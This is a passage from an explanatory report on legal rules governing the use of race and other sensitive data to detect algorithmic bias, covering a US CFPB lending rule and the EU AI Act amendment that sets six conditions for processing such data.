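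The CFPB rule also adds restrictions on special purpose credit programmes, which lenders can create for groups that would otherwise struggle to get credit. Under the earlier rules, a lender could ask applicants about their race if race was a condition of joining. If the restrictions led to fewer programmes, lenders would have fewer chances to collect self-reported race.

In lending, the CFPB has moved in the opposite direction from Tucker's proposal. Algorithmic exclusion usually results from a neutral requirement, such as having a credit score, rather than an intention to exclude Black people, so disparate-impact law is the most natural way to challenge it.

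### Sensitive data in EU law

EU law restricts the use of data about race or ethnic origin, health and some other sensitive subjects. Gender and age are not in this protected category, although ordinary privacy rules still apply to them. A European auditor therefore faces more legal obstacles to recording that a user is Black than to recording the user's gender.

The EU's AI Act originally allowed developers of high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools, to process sensitive data when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems and models. These organisations can use it only if the possible bias is likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The amendment entered into force on 27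 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

A company must meet six conditions. It must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough, and record why it needs the sensitive data. It must limit reuse of the sensitive data, control access to it and prevent other parties from accessing it. It must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

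The ban on access by other parties could complicate audits that rely on an outside partner. He and colleagues see multi-party computation as a promising way to comply with EU law, but in the version they describe, a third party receives the applicant's answer. Whether that is allowed may depend on who counts in law as the data's collector and who counts as another party.

Before the amendment passed, EU privacy authorities asked for a clearly defined scope, strong safeguards and a continued test of strict necessity, the National Law Review reported in 2026. The final text keeps the strict necessity test and applies the same six conditions to everyone.

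The wider permission lets companies use sensitive data to test whether their systems treat ethnic groups differently, but it does not require them to do so. The AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to look for bias, but the amendment delays that duty until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Companies may use the data to prepare before then.
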